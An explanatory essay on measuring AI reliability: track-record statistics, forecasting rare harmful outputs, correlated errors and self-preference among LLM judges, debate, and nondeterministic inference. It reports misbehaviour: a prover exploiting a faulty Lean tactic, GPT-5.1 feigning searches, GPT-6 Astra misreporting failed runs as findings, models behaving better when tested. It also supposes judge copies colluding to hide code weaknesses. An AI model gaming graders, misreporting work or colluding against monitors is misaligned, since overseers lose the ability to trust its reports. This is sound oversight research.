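A system's errors can be exploited even when no one means to attack it. Most job applicants only want an interview, but they still learn which phrases a screening program favours. When a developer uses one model to grade another during training, the training rewards whatever the grader overrates, so it becomes a search for the grader's errors. DeepSeek's prover came to exploit a faulty tactic in Lean in much this way. Even an agent working alone, if it considers thousands of plans and carries out the one it rates highest, will tend to choose one it has overrated.

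A system can therefore lose its protection without changing. Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide which X-rays a doctor should read first, and the model has an excellent record over five years. If clinics learn that a high score gets their patients seen sooner, some may adjust the contrast of their images until the score goes up. The five-year record would still be accurate, but it would describe only unadjusted images.

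## Flight software and the arithmetic of failure-free operation

A track record can mislead even when nobody is looking for a system's weaknesses, because it may be too short. If failures kill people, the acceptable failure rate may be so low that no practical amount of failure-free operation could confirm that the system meets it.

The best-known example is the civil aviation target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why the figure is less extreme than it sounds. If one system on an airliner only just meets the target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of suffering such a failure during thirty years of service. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so the fleet's total risk is higher.

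### Three divided by n

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each hour, and what happens in one hour has no effect on any other. The chance of n hours without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. We want the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- Taking logarithms, n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
- When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

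If a system's true failure rate were higher than 3/n, it would have less than a 5% chance of completing n trials without a failure. After n trials without a failure, statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. For example, if a ticket machine serves 300 passengers without jamming, we can say with 95% confidence that it jams for fewer than one passenger in 100.

To meet the aviation target, 3/n must be one in a billion, so n must be three billion hours. A year has about 8,766 hours, so one system would have to run for roughly 340,000 years without failing. If it failed once, it would need about 4.7 billion hours in total.

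### Butler and Finelli's shortcuts

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli asked in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long testers would have to wait to see one failure. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or an average of one failure every 10 billion hours.

| Copies on test | Expected wait for the first failure |
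|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They also examined several ways to shorten the testing. One is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement in reliability. For one program with published test data, they calculated that testers would need to remove 23 faults, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years, coincidentally the same figure as before. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause failures most often show up first, so each repair tends to remove less risk than the one before. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

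Testing faster than real time helps with slow systems. If a program receives one input a day and testers can try ten a second, the required testing time falls to about 16 months. But flight-control software already handles ten or more inputs a second, which leaves little room to speed up testing.

The remaining shortcut is diversity, in which three teams write separate versions of a program and the system follows the majority. As with the proof checkers, multiplying the failure rates is valid only if the versions fail independently. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than independence would predict.

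Testing cannot establish independence at this level either. Butler and Finelli describe software versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure. Anyone who concluded from that that the versions were independent would think the system more than 300 times as reliable as it was.

### An even chance of doing it again

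Littlewood and Strigini asked a more direct question. If a system has run for t hours without failing, what is the chance that it will run for another t? They used Bayesian statistics, which starts with a belief about the failure rate λ and updates it with evidence. To represent someone with no prior knowledge, they treated every value of λ as equally likely:

- If the rate is λ, the chance of t hours without a failure is e^(−λt).
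- After t clean hours, the belief in each λ is therefore proportional to e^(−λt). Scaling it to a total of 1 gives t × e^(−λt).
- The chance of s more clean hours is the average of e^(−λs) over this belief, which works out as t/(t + s).

When s equals t, the probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running another 1,000, but only about one chance in a thousand of running another million. We would have to observe a billion failure-free hours before the system had an even chance of completing another billion.

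Littlewood and Strigini admit that this starting belief is unrealistic, so they also tried more favourable ones. They asked what someone would have to believe beforehand for a 1,000-hour test to leave them thinking the system had an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one example, the person gives the system a 46% chance before the test and 50% after it, so nearly all of that confidence came from the starting belief.

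A developer's track record adds only limited assurance. If a method has worked all n times it was tried, and we began with no opinion of it, the chance that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, the chance of failure on the next is one in twelve, and even this assumes that the next product resembles the earlier ones. On that evidence alone, an AI company that has released ten models without a disaster can claim about an 11-in-12 chance that the eleventh will also avoid one.

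Some complex systems do achieve extremely low failure rates, but people learn this from years of widespread use. American telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

Regulators had to approve software without waiting that long. According to Littlewood and Strigini, aviation authorities asked for good development practice rather than setting a numerical limit on software errors, because no available method could show that a program met such a limit. British nuclear guidelines instead barred designers from ever assuming that safety software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection.

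The nuclear approach seems better, because 30,000 demands without a failure are enough to check the assumption by the 3/n rule. It could also work for AI. A bank that uses a model to detect fraud could plan for the model to miss one case in 10,000, and limit large transfers independently of the model.

### What other evidence can add

Statisticians have since developed *conservative Bayesian inference*, a more careful way to combine a track record with other evidence. An engineer can rarely justify a complete starting belief about every possible failure rate, but may be able to defend a single statement, such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is below this level". The method finds the least favourable result that any starting belief consistent with that statement would give.

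*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to self-driving cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Under the 3/n rule, a company would need 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars are at least this safe.

Now suppose the company designed its cars to be a hundred times safer than human drivers and is 90% sure, before any road tests, that it succeeded. In the least favourable case, the other 10% of its belief is on cars only slightly more dangerous than human drivers, because these are the hardest to detect. The calculation is easiest with odds:

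1. The company starts with odds of 9 to 1 that its cars are safe enough.
2. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the clean miles must multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1.
3. If h is the human death rate per mile and g is the company's goal, n clean miles multiply the odds by e^((h − g)n). This reaches 2.1 at about 69 million miles.

A company that is only 10% sure starts with odds of 1 to 9. It has to multiply those odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles, far more than the simple rule requires.

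The strong belief therefore saves about 200 million miles, but the company needs good grounds for it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety system, such as one that stops the car, could provide these grounds because engineers can check it by traditional methods. The framework that Moon and Varshney verified could provide similar grounds for some of an AI agent's actions, but no comparable component exists for most of a language model's output.

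To reach 95% confidence, the same calculation would require about 755 million failure-free hours of testing, or 86,000 years for one system, even if we were 90% sure beforehand that the system was a hundred times better than the aviation target. Someone who was already 95% sure would not need to test at all. The method shows how much of the final confidence came before testing, which is useful when a developer presents a short test as strong evidence.

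### Four assumptions, applied to AI models

All these calculations depend on conditions that are reasonable for a finished flight-control program:

- The system does not change.
- The conditions of use do not change.
- Someone notices every failure.
- The system behaves the same whether or not anyone is observing it.

AI developers replace their models within months. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, analysed four models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series using conversations from only eight months. One of the models, GPT-5.1, misbehaved in a new way, using a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The rates of known misbehaviours also varied while a single model was in service, perhaps partly because OpenAI changed the model's instructions.

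Zhao and colleagues calculated how much evidence such a change can require. Suppose the old version of a car has driven its 69 million failure-free miles. If the company is 99% sure that a new version is no more dangerous, the new version needs another 19 million. If the company is only 80% sure, the new version needs 170 million, because that is weaker than the company's initial confidence in the old version. A developer that has retrained a large network would find even 80% confidence hard to justify.

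People also keep finding new uses for AI models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. When staff began using it, it failed in ways the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, added tests and monitoring, and then restored access for a limited group.

Changes as small as rewording a question can matter too. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had another model reword harmful questions without trying to make them more persuasive. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer when asked how to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19% for the worst of 25 rewordings. A clean record with one wording may therefore be poor evidence about another, even when nobody is deliberately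 searching for failures as the adversaries did with KataGo.

A plane crash is hard to miss, but people may never discover that a model gave bad advice or lied. If they notice only a fraction d of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 3/(dn), so catching one failure in ten makes the bound ten times as high. If they never recognise a certain kind of failure, a clean record puts no bound on its rate.

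The last assumption fails for a model that behaves better when it recognises a test, and more test hours of the same kind would not correct the error.

### A billion messages a day

AI models do have a great advantage over aircraft in how much they are used. Angell and colleagues note that people send language models billions of queries a day. If a model answered a billion messages and reliable monitoring found no serious failure, the 3/n rule would put the rate of serious failures below three in a billion messages. No aircraft could build up a comparable number of flight hours in a day.

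This record is excellent evidence about common behaviour, such as how often a model invents a reference or refuses a reasonable request. Developers can measure these rates precisely and see within days whether a new model is worse. For a model that only answers everyday questions, the record might provide most of the assurance people need.

But most messages give a model little opportunity to do serious harm. Suppose only one in ten million gives it a real opportunity, for example because the model controls important equipment. A billion messages then contain 100 such opportunities. If all 100 pass safely, the 3/n rule still allows a failure rate as high as 3% in these situations.

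This hardly matters while the opportunities stay rare. But if companies give agents more power and the opportunities become a thousand times as common, the next billion messages will contain 100,000, and the old record could not rule out disaster in 3,000 of them. To learn about dangerous situations, developers have to count them separately, which makes the total number of messages almost irrelevant.

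### Forecasting failures before they happen

The 3/n rule uses only whether a failure occurred. A language model usually samples its words at random, so the same question may get a safe answer on one run and a harmful one on the next. Developers can learn more from a safe answer by measuring how likely a harmful one was.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities to predict how a model will behave on a much larger set of queries. They found that the highest probabilities tend to follow a pattern as the number of queries grows. Suppose the worst query in a typical hundred has a 10^−6 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in a thousand has a 10^−4 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the worst query in 10,000 will have about one chance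 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about one in 60. In practice, the method fits this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

They tested it on Anthropic's Claude models, using queries that asked for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. From 900 queries, they forecast the highest probability among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the set sizes they tried, that share fell to 72%, and about a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error.

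Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because measuring every possible harmful answer would have taken too much computation. No forecast covered more than a thousandfold increase in queries. The new queries came from the same source as the old ones, and nobody adapted them to the model's weaknesses. The method therefore accounts for more queries but not for a change in how people use the model.

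Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed to estimate how often a model gives rare harmful answers. They adjust the model's internal signals to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the adjustment. If the altered model is a thousand times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, they count each instance of that answer as a thousandth of an occurrence. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

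Angell and colleagues' results also show that testing only one answer per question can miss many harmful answers. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful questions, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. After 10,000 attempts per question, it had answered 74% of the questions harmfully at least once. They tested only fairly small models answering single questions, and another AI model judged which answers were harmful, so its mistakes affect the estimates.

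In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues forecast how often new models would misbehave after release. They took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply, and had the new model write another. They then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared their forecasts for GPT-5.4 with what happened after its release. They report that forecasts across the GPT-5 series were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It put one kind of misbehaviour, the calculator trick, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, when the true figure was 35.2.

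Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that each misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. But of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation gave the better forecast for eight. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service, which engineers can probably reduce.

These forecasts can be checked after release, which makes them more useful than tests that give no expected rate. But OpenAI says the simulation cannot measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Even if we count a message as an hour of flight, that rate is 5,000 times the target failure rate in aviation. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would occur about a hundred times in a billion conversations, but a simulation of a million would have about a 90% chance of missing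 it.

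## Language models that check other language models

No group of people could read a billion messages a day, so developers who want to find rare failures rely heavily on other language models to read them. Researchers call a model in this role a *judge*, and they call a group of judges that vote a *panel*. Unlike a proof checker, a judge needs no exact specification, so it can give a verdict on medical advice or a research plan. But the verdict may be wrong, and a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first.

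Engineers had already met this problem with ordinary programs. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) compared 27 versions of a program that decided whether radar echoes came from a threat. Students at two universities wrote the versions separately, yet two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million test inputs. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. Some students had made mistakes in the same parts of the geometry. For example, more than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle at one of them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0.

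Writing 27 versions of a program was expensive then. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are trying multiple versions again now that language models write code cheaply. Extra language-model judges are also cheap, so the main question is how much each one improves the checking.

### The value of a second judge

Suppose that two judges each miss a bad answer with probability p, and that users receive an answer only if both judges approve it. Let r be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both judges always miss the same answers. The chance that both miss is

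- p² + r × p(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that both judges miss if they are independent. The second is the covariance of the two misses, which equals their correlation times p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no event with probability p.

With p = 0.01 and r = 0.3, the formula gives 0.0001 + 0.00297, or about 0.0031, which is about 31 times the figure for independent judges. Dividing by p gives p + r(1 − p), or about 31%, which is the probability that the second judge misses a bad answer the first has missed. The second judge therefore catches about 69% of the bad answers the first misses, compared with 99% for an independent judge.

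If r stays the same, the gap is proportionally larger for more accurate judges. With p = 0.001 and r = 0.3, the two judges miss together about 300 times as often as independent judges would. Multiplying the two error rates therefore overestimates safety by a larger factor for excellent judges than for mediocre ones.

### Shared mistakes across hundreds of models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. They counted how often two models chose the same answer on questions that both got wrong.

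| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

On HuggingFace, sharing a developer raised the agreement between two models by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an underlying design raised it by about 8. More accurate models agreed more often even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these factors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

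This measure differs from the r in the formula because it ignores how often two models go wrong on the same question. But it matters for a judge that compares other models' answers with its own, because such a judge will accept any wrong answer it shares. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, each judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. It also underrated stronger models, because it marked their right answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong. This kind of judge is therefore least useful for supervising a model more capable than itself.

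*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. If C is how often the two models agree and E is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree, the measure is (C − E)/(1 − E). Suppose two models each get 90% of a set of ten-option questions right. Independent models would agree on about 81%. If these two agree on 90.5%, halfway from 81% to 100%, the measure is about 0.5. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also detects when two models nearly chose the same answer.

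Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is fair, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, it fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version, the Llama model had scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%.

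They also sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes.

### Nine judges with about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much independent information a panel of model judges provides. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, their average verdict is as variable as that of k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges. Kohli had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

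All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's unanimous verdicts were right 91% of the time, but those of nine equally accurate, independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. The best single judge did at least as well as the panel on all three of Kohli's sets of sentences.

In this test, an answer counted as right if it agreed with the majority of 100 people, who often disagreed with each other. Some of the shared errors may therefore be defensible readings that most models favour. But Kohli again found about two effective votes on RewardBench, a set of paired answers in which one is supposed to be clearly better.

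In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models on 400 pairs from RewardBench. One panel consisted of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
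| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT, Claude and Grok erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The formula gives a similar figure, 7.4, for judges that are wrong 8% of the time and whose errors have a correlation of 0.56.

The most correlated panel still gave the best verdicts on these pairs. Adding five weak judges gave more independent votes, but many were wrong. On 300 pairs about safety, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% against 68.0% for GPT, Claude and Grok. A more diverse panel is worth using when the extra judges are nearly as good as the others, but it can make the verdicts worse when they are much weaker.

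The correlation of 0.56 may also overstate how alike these judges are, because some of the reference answers could be wrong. Suppose that 4% of them are, and that each judge independently makes real errors on another 4% of pairs. The judges would all be marked wrong for answering the mislabelled pairs correctly, and this alone would produce a correlation of about 0.48. When Hossain and colleagues added wrong labels to their test of ten small-model judges, the correlation barely changed. But those judges made so many real errors that a few wrong labels could have little effect, so the test does not show whether wrong labels inflate the correlation for leading models.

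### Judges that prefer their own work

A judge may also favour answers it wrote itself. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, an early study, had models score summaries of the same articles from one to five and compared the scores each model gave its own summaries with those it gave other models' summaries. GPT-4 was much better than two weaker models at recognising its own text.

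*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) sets out several possible explanations for a model's preference for its own answers. Its answers may be better. It may prefer familiar text. It may write in the style it considers good. Or it may recognise its own work and favour it. These explanations call for different remedies, since removing names and rewriting answers in a neutral style would help with a bias towards a style but not with a shared misconception.

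Some of the reported bias of models toward their own answers comes from poor measurement. A model that gets a question wrong will often also judge other answers to it inaccurately, which can look like a preference for its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controlled for this by comparing each judge with models of similar ability. The average preference nearly disappeared on a set of mathematics problems, but 7 of the 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers on general-knowledge questions.

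Greater ability does not seem to remove the bias. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models and, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that more advanced models were no less biased and sometimes more so. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that handle both images and text, found that a model can also favor others in its family. Nine of the paper's 12 comparisons between different Qwen-based models showed this preference.

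Even an unbiased judge may miss a mistake that it could have made itself. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as designing charts and planning research, and graded the results by the standard they expect of people. In a later round, none of six models met that standard (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

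In one first-round task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, which is the kind of mistake a judge has to catch. A judge that also missed the problem with the setup would have approved the report.

### Why models err alike

Shared ancestry is the best-supported cause of models making the same mistakes. A model built from another keeps many of the original's mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a Llama model adapted to handle images gave the same wrong answer as a closely related text model on 97% of the questions both got wrong. Hossain and colleagues trained one Qwen model twice with different random choices, and the two versions had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

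But ancestry cannot be the whole explanation. Among the six leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the correlation was about the same for pairs from different companies (0.42) as for pairs of Gemini models (0.40). Using judges from competing companies therefore added almost no independence in that test.

Language models may make the same mistakes because some questions are harder than others, which was one explanation Knight and Leveson suggested for their programmers' shared errors. Difficulty seems to explain less than one might expect. Kohli measured it by how much people disagreed, and it accounted for only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy on the main set of sentences and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more alike on harder questions. Neither result rules out questions that people find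 easy but that lead language models to the same wrong answer.

Similar training methods and overlapping training data are also plausible causes, but the evidence is thin. Goel and colleagues found a stronger link between capability and shared mistakes in models trained to follow instructions. When Hossain and colleagues trained three small models further with reinforcement learning, the error correlation between the resulting judges fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. That was a light adjustment to small models and may not resemble what the leading companies do. Most developers train on much of the same public text, and many also train on text that other models wrote. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to make a model less similar to others without making it worse, which Goel and colleagues call an open problem.

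### Could copies of a model cooperate?

Besides making accidental errors, a judge might knowingly approve a bad answer because another copy of the same model wrote it.

A model that has picked up an aim its developers would reject might hide a weakness in some code. If the judge is a copy of that model, it may have the same aim and recognize what the weakness is for. The two copies would not need to exchange messages to coordinate, since each could predict the other's choice from what it would do itself. On such outputs r would be close to 1, even if it were 0.3 on ordinary mistakes, and no average over ordinary questions would reveal this.

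Researchers have observed that models share mistakes, that many favour their own text, and that some can recognise it. None of the experiments on shared errors or self-preference tested whether a judge would knowingly approve something harmful, so that remains conjecture. A judge that favours a familiar style may also look just like one that is protecting a copy of itself. Goel and colleagues mention scheming between similar agents only as a possibility for future study.

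The possibility that the judge and the producer might cooperate still affects the choice of judge. A model from another company may make many of the same ordinary mistakes as the producer, but it is probably less likely to share a hidden aim that arose by accident in one company's training. Using another company's model therefore makes more sense as a precaution against cooperation than against ordinary errors.

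### What imperfect judges can still do

A correlated judge is much better than none. Even with the figures for GPT, Claude and Grok, a second judge would catch about 40% of the errors the first one missed. Judges are also cheap enough to run on every message, whereas people can read only a sample. However, adding a judge can increase false alarms. If each of two judges wrongly rejects 5% of good answers and either can block an answer, together they may block up to 10% of good answers.

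Differences in knowledge can also make a weak model useful to a strong one. Goel and colleagues used small models, each trained for a particular task, to label training examples for larger ones. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, exceeding the small models' 79.2%. They gained most where the two models' errors differed most.

Running the same judge repeatedly can remove random errors but not consistent ones. Giving judges different evidence should help more. *JuryProbe* (2026) deals with panels whose members all miss the same false claim. It estimates when this is likely and sends the risky approvals to a second stage, which checks the claim against sources. A source can reveal an error that another judge with the same training may also miss.

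Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of answers that people have verified. This works for common mistakes but not for rare ones. If two judges both miss 0.31% of bad answers, a set of 1,000 verified bad answers would contain only about three that both miss. People also have to find those 1,000 bad answers, and the ones they recognise most easily may be the ones the judges recognise too.

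### Debate between models

A more ambitious method, called *debate*, uses one model to show a judge errors in another's answer that the judge could not have found alone. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. Two models, often copies of each other, argue for different answers. A weaker judge picks the winner, and training rewards that model.

Suppose that a company has about a million invoices and one model claims that they add up to $40 million. The judge has time to look at only one invoice. The debate could go as follows:

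1. The first model splits the invoices into two halves and states a total for each. The judge checks that the two totals add up to $40 million.
2. The second model says which half has the wrong total.
3. The first model splits that half in two, and so on.
4. After 20 rounds only one invoice is left, and the judge reads it.

If the original total was wrong, at least one half has a wrong total at every stage, so an honest opponent can always lead the judge to a false figure. If the total was right, an honest first model can state true figures throughout, and the objection fails when the judge reads the last invoice. The judge can settle a claim about a million invoices by doing 20 additions and reading one invoice. In the idealised mathematics, debate lets a judge with limited time settle a wider range of questions than written proofs are thought to allow, including some that may have no short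 proof.

The method depends on several assumptions:

- The question breaks down into steps that the judge can assess.
- The judge decides the last step correctly.
- The honest model can find the false step.
- The two models really compete.

Invoices satisfy the first assumption, but advice to a patient often does not. The third assumption can fail even on technical questions. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater could build a long argument with an error that neither side can locate, even if the honest debater correctly rejects the conclusion. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proposed a version of debate that avoids this problem in theory, provided that the answer does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities given to the steps.

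Experiments have given debate some support. In the 2018 proposal, a judge program had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59% of the time when the pixels were random and 89% of the time when two debaters chose them. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had judges answer questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Debate raised the accuracy of model judges from 48% without help to 76%, and that of human judges from 60% to 88%.

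Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks the same year, with weak models judging stronger ones. Debate did better than having a single model argue for an answer that might be wrong. Compared with having the judge answer alone, debate helped when the debaters could read something the judge couldn't, but the results were mixed for tasks such as mathematics and logic. The strongest evidence for debate therefore comes from cases where the judge lacked information that the debaters could quote. Quoting doesn't help a judge who can't follow the argument, which may happen when the judge is assessing a highly capable AI system.

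Correlated errors limit debate as well. If two copies of a model share a false belief about a drug, neither will challenge it, just as nanoda and Lean's official kernel both accepted one of the bogus proofs found in August. Debaters built on different companies' models could expose some of these beliefs, but when a judge built on GPT, Claude or Grok missed an error, each of the other two also missed it about 60% of the time.

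## Language models that answer the same prompt differently from run to run

A test result is easier to trust if other people can repeat the test and get the same result. Every faulty Pentium, for example, gave the same wrong answer to the same division. Language models are usually not this repeatable, whether they are taking a test or judging one. The same model can answer the same question differently, even when users turn off the setting meant to vary its answers.

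### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a September 2025 experiment in which the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model. Each answer was 1,000 *tokens* long, tokens being the words and pieces of words that language models read and write. The settings should have made all the answers identical, but the model gave 80 different ones, and the most common appeared only 78 times.

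All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed after the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in", where 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both continuations are true. Later differences split the answers further.

### How the order of a sum changes an answer

To write each token, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then normally draws one at random according to these probabilities, so answers vary by design. A setting called *temperature* controls how much the draw favours the most probable tokens. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which engineers call *greedy decoding*. The Feynman experiment used a temperature of zero, so random sampling cannot explain the 80 answers.

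A language model that samples randomly can still repeat an answer exactly. The random numbers come from a formula that starts from a number called a *seed*, and reusing the seed can produce the same draws. The answer repeats only if the probabilities are also the same, and differences in rounding can change them.

Many language models run in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which has only eight significant bits. It can hold 256 and 258 but not 257, so under the IEEE 754 rule for ties, 256 + 1 gives 256. Suppose we want to add 256, 1 and 1:

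- From left to right, 256 + 1 gives 256, and adding the other 1 gives 256 again.
- If we add the two 1s first, we get 2, and 256 + 2 is exactly 258.

A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token. Each addition follows the rounding rule, but adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total, so the model's probabilities depend slightly on the order.

That order can depend on how busy the server is. A graphics processor, or GPU, has many cores and works most efficiently when all of them are in use, so servers process many users' requests together in a *batch*. With a large batch, each core can work out whole sums alone. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then combine their partial totals. In our example, a single core adding from left to right would get 256. If one core held the 256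 while another added the two 1s, the total would be 258.

Such differences usually have no visible effect, but they can change the output when two tokens are almost equally probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model assigned "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same prompt, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token however small the margin, so the two runs continued with different words.

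One changed token can redirect the rest of the answer, because the model chooses each token based on everything it has written so far. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches. The two versions of an answer often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

### Why parallel hardware is not the main cause

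Many engineers attribute these differences to the unpredictable order in which a GPU's cores finish their work. If the software added each result as it arrived, the total could change from run to run. Yuan and colleagues gave this explanation, and Thinking Machines Lab quotes them as an example of the common belief.

The GPU programs that produce a language model's answers normally do not add results in order of arrival, although some other GPU programs do. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, and the results matched to the last bit. But when it multiplied one row of a matrix alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, the results for that row differed.

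A server that received exactly the same requests in the same batches would therefore give the same answers. But users can't control what other users send, so to each user the answers seem to vary by chance. These servers lack *batch invariance*, the property that a model's output for one request does not depend on the other requests processed with it. Servers that use other kinds of processor have the same problem. Software can make the answers repeatable by keeping the order of each sum constant, without any change to the hardware.

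### Test scores that depend on the server

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on test scores. They ran four small models with greedy decoding in 12 setups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The effect was largest for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length before it answers. Its accuracy on 30 problems from a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the setups, so the best and worst setups must have differed by more than five correct answers. The length of its answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens.

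These are extreme figures from a very small test. The same model's accuracy varied by about one point on a set of 500 problems, and the two models that did not reason at length varied by less than two points even on the 30 problems. Small differences have more chances to change a token during long reasoning, and on a short test each changed answer moves the score by more than three points. A researcher comparing two models with one run each on such a test could easily mistake the effect of a different GPU for an improvement.

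### Safety verdicts that change

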